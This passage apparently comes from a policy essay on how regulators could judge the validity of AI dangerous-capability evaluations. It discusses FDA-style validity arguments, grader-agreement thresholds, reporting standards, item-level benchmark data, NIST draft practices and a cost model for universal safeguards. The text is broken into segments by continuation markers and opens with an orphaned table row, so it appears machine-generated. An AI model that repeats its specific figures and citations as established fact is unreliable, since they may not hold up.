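| Help decide the order in which evaluators examine models | Low | Low | Low |

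The first use needs a complete argument with outside review. The third might need a page.

The FDA draft lists five possible responses when the evidence falls short. The company can add other kinds of evidence, assess the model more rigorously or give it more data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modeling approach, or revise or drop the proposed use. The developer whose model solved 12 of 40 exercises could similarly hire professional hackers, run more exercises, monitor its users, build a better test, or stop claiming the exemption.

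A developer could abuse the first response by adding a weak staff survey and then claiming that the score has little influence. The regulator should lower the rating only if the added evidence could reverse the decision by itself.

The framework answers several parts of the skeptic's objection. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan before carrying out the plan, so the argument can start before anyone knows the results. After a change to the model, a company may have to repeat only some of the steps. But the FDA can wait for better evidence because a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. Most AI regulators lack that power, and a developer can usually release its model without approval.

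*Measurement Without Validity* applies the same idea to grading. It would require graders' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, to reach 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or compliance. In its survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Such a rule would catch inconsistent grading but not a test that measures the wrong thing, because graders can agree perfectly about that test.

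### What lighter rules would catch

#### Reporting standards

A regulator could simply require developers to describe their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For example, a report should give the number of questions, the exact model version, human experts' scores, and the findings that would falsify the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent organization and includes that organization's statement in the report.

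Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed at the time and predated the standard. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining 7, including the one about falsifying the conclusion.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of those tests.

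Reporting standards would catch missing comparisons and unexplained changes to a test, but not a clearly described test that has little to do with the danger. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluations or the conclusions about risk.

#### Data on every question

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish each question, the conditions, the model's response and its score, instead of only the total. The archive built for the paper holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. With such data, anyone can check whether models that do well on the rest of a test also do well on a given question. For one question from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the correlation between the two scores was 0.84. For others it was around zero or negative, which can be a sign of a wrong answer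 key.

Another test in the archive, meant to measure deduction, has about 1,000 puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. A statistical analysis sorted the puzzles into three groups that depended almost entirely on the correct answer. All the puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models' scores therefore partly reflected which animals they tend to name, which a total score would not have revealed.

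Publishing the questions might contaminate future models' training data. A new NIST program does the opposite and keeps its test data secret, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. The proposal allows embargoes and access limited to verified users, and limited access seems the only sensible option for hacking exercises.

Item-level data would make it possible to find bad questions and unintended shortcuts, but not to tell how a model performs outside the test. They are also less useful for rule-out claims. If every model fails an exercise, its correlation with the other exercises is undefined, so a broken exercise looks the same in the scores as a very hard one.

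#### NIST's draft practices

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 on choosing a benchmark to fit an objective, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The practices include looking for bugs and qualifying claims. An evaluator who followed them would probably catch many faults in scoring and generalization.

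Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft focuses too much on average accuracy. An AI model that solves 70 percent of 40 tasks might fail the same 12 every time, or a different 12 each time. The second model is more dangerous if misused, because an attacker who keeps retrying could eventually get it to solve all 40. The Princeton researchers run each task five times to tell such models apart.

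The draft would miss a bad decision based on a good score, because it doesn't require anyone to review the argument or act on it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, even excludes the interpretation of results from its guide to good practice. A second NIST draft, from August, starts with what an organization wants to learn and builds the test around that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies against treating this second draft as something to pass, but Power would expect many of them to do so.

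#### Precaution without a score

Finally, a regulator could ignore test scores and require safeguards for every model above a certain size. No developer of such a model could then escape the duties through a mistaken rule-out claim. But the rule would miss dangerous smaller models and burden harmless large ones, and it would not work for measures too drastic to apply to every large model, such as a ban on release.

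The virology example can be used to estimate when a validity argument is better than putting safeguards on every model. If one needless set of safeguards counts as one unit of loss, safeguarding all 100 models leads to a loss of 80 units. Following the score leads to a loss of 44 if the test catches 98 percent of capable models, but 124 if it catches only 90 percent. A sound argument for the better test therefore saves 36 units per 100 models, or 0.36 per model, compared with safeguarding them all. If the shared argument and a supplement cost about €37,000 per model, they pay for themselves once the safeguards cost more than about €100,000 per model. Below that, a developer should just accept the safeguards.

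A bad argument that passes review loses 44 units per 100 models, because developers rely on a test that is worse than none. If *π* is the probability that an accepted argument is right, the requirement does better than universal safeguards only if

$$36\pi > 44(1-\pi), \quad \text{that is, } \pi > 55\%$$

even before anyone pays for the paperwork. Careful reviewers might well exceed that rate. If they approve whatever they receive, the rate depends entirely on the developers, who save money whenever a bad argument passes.
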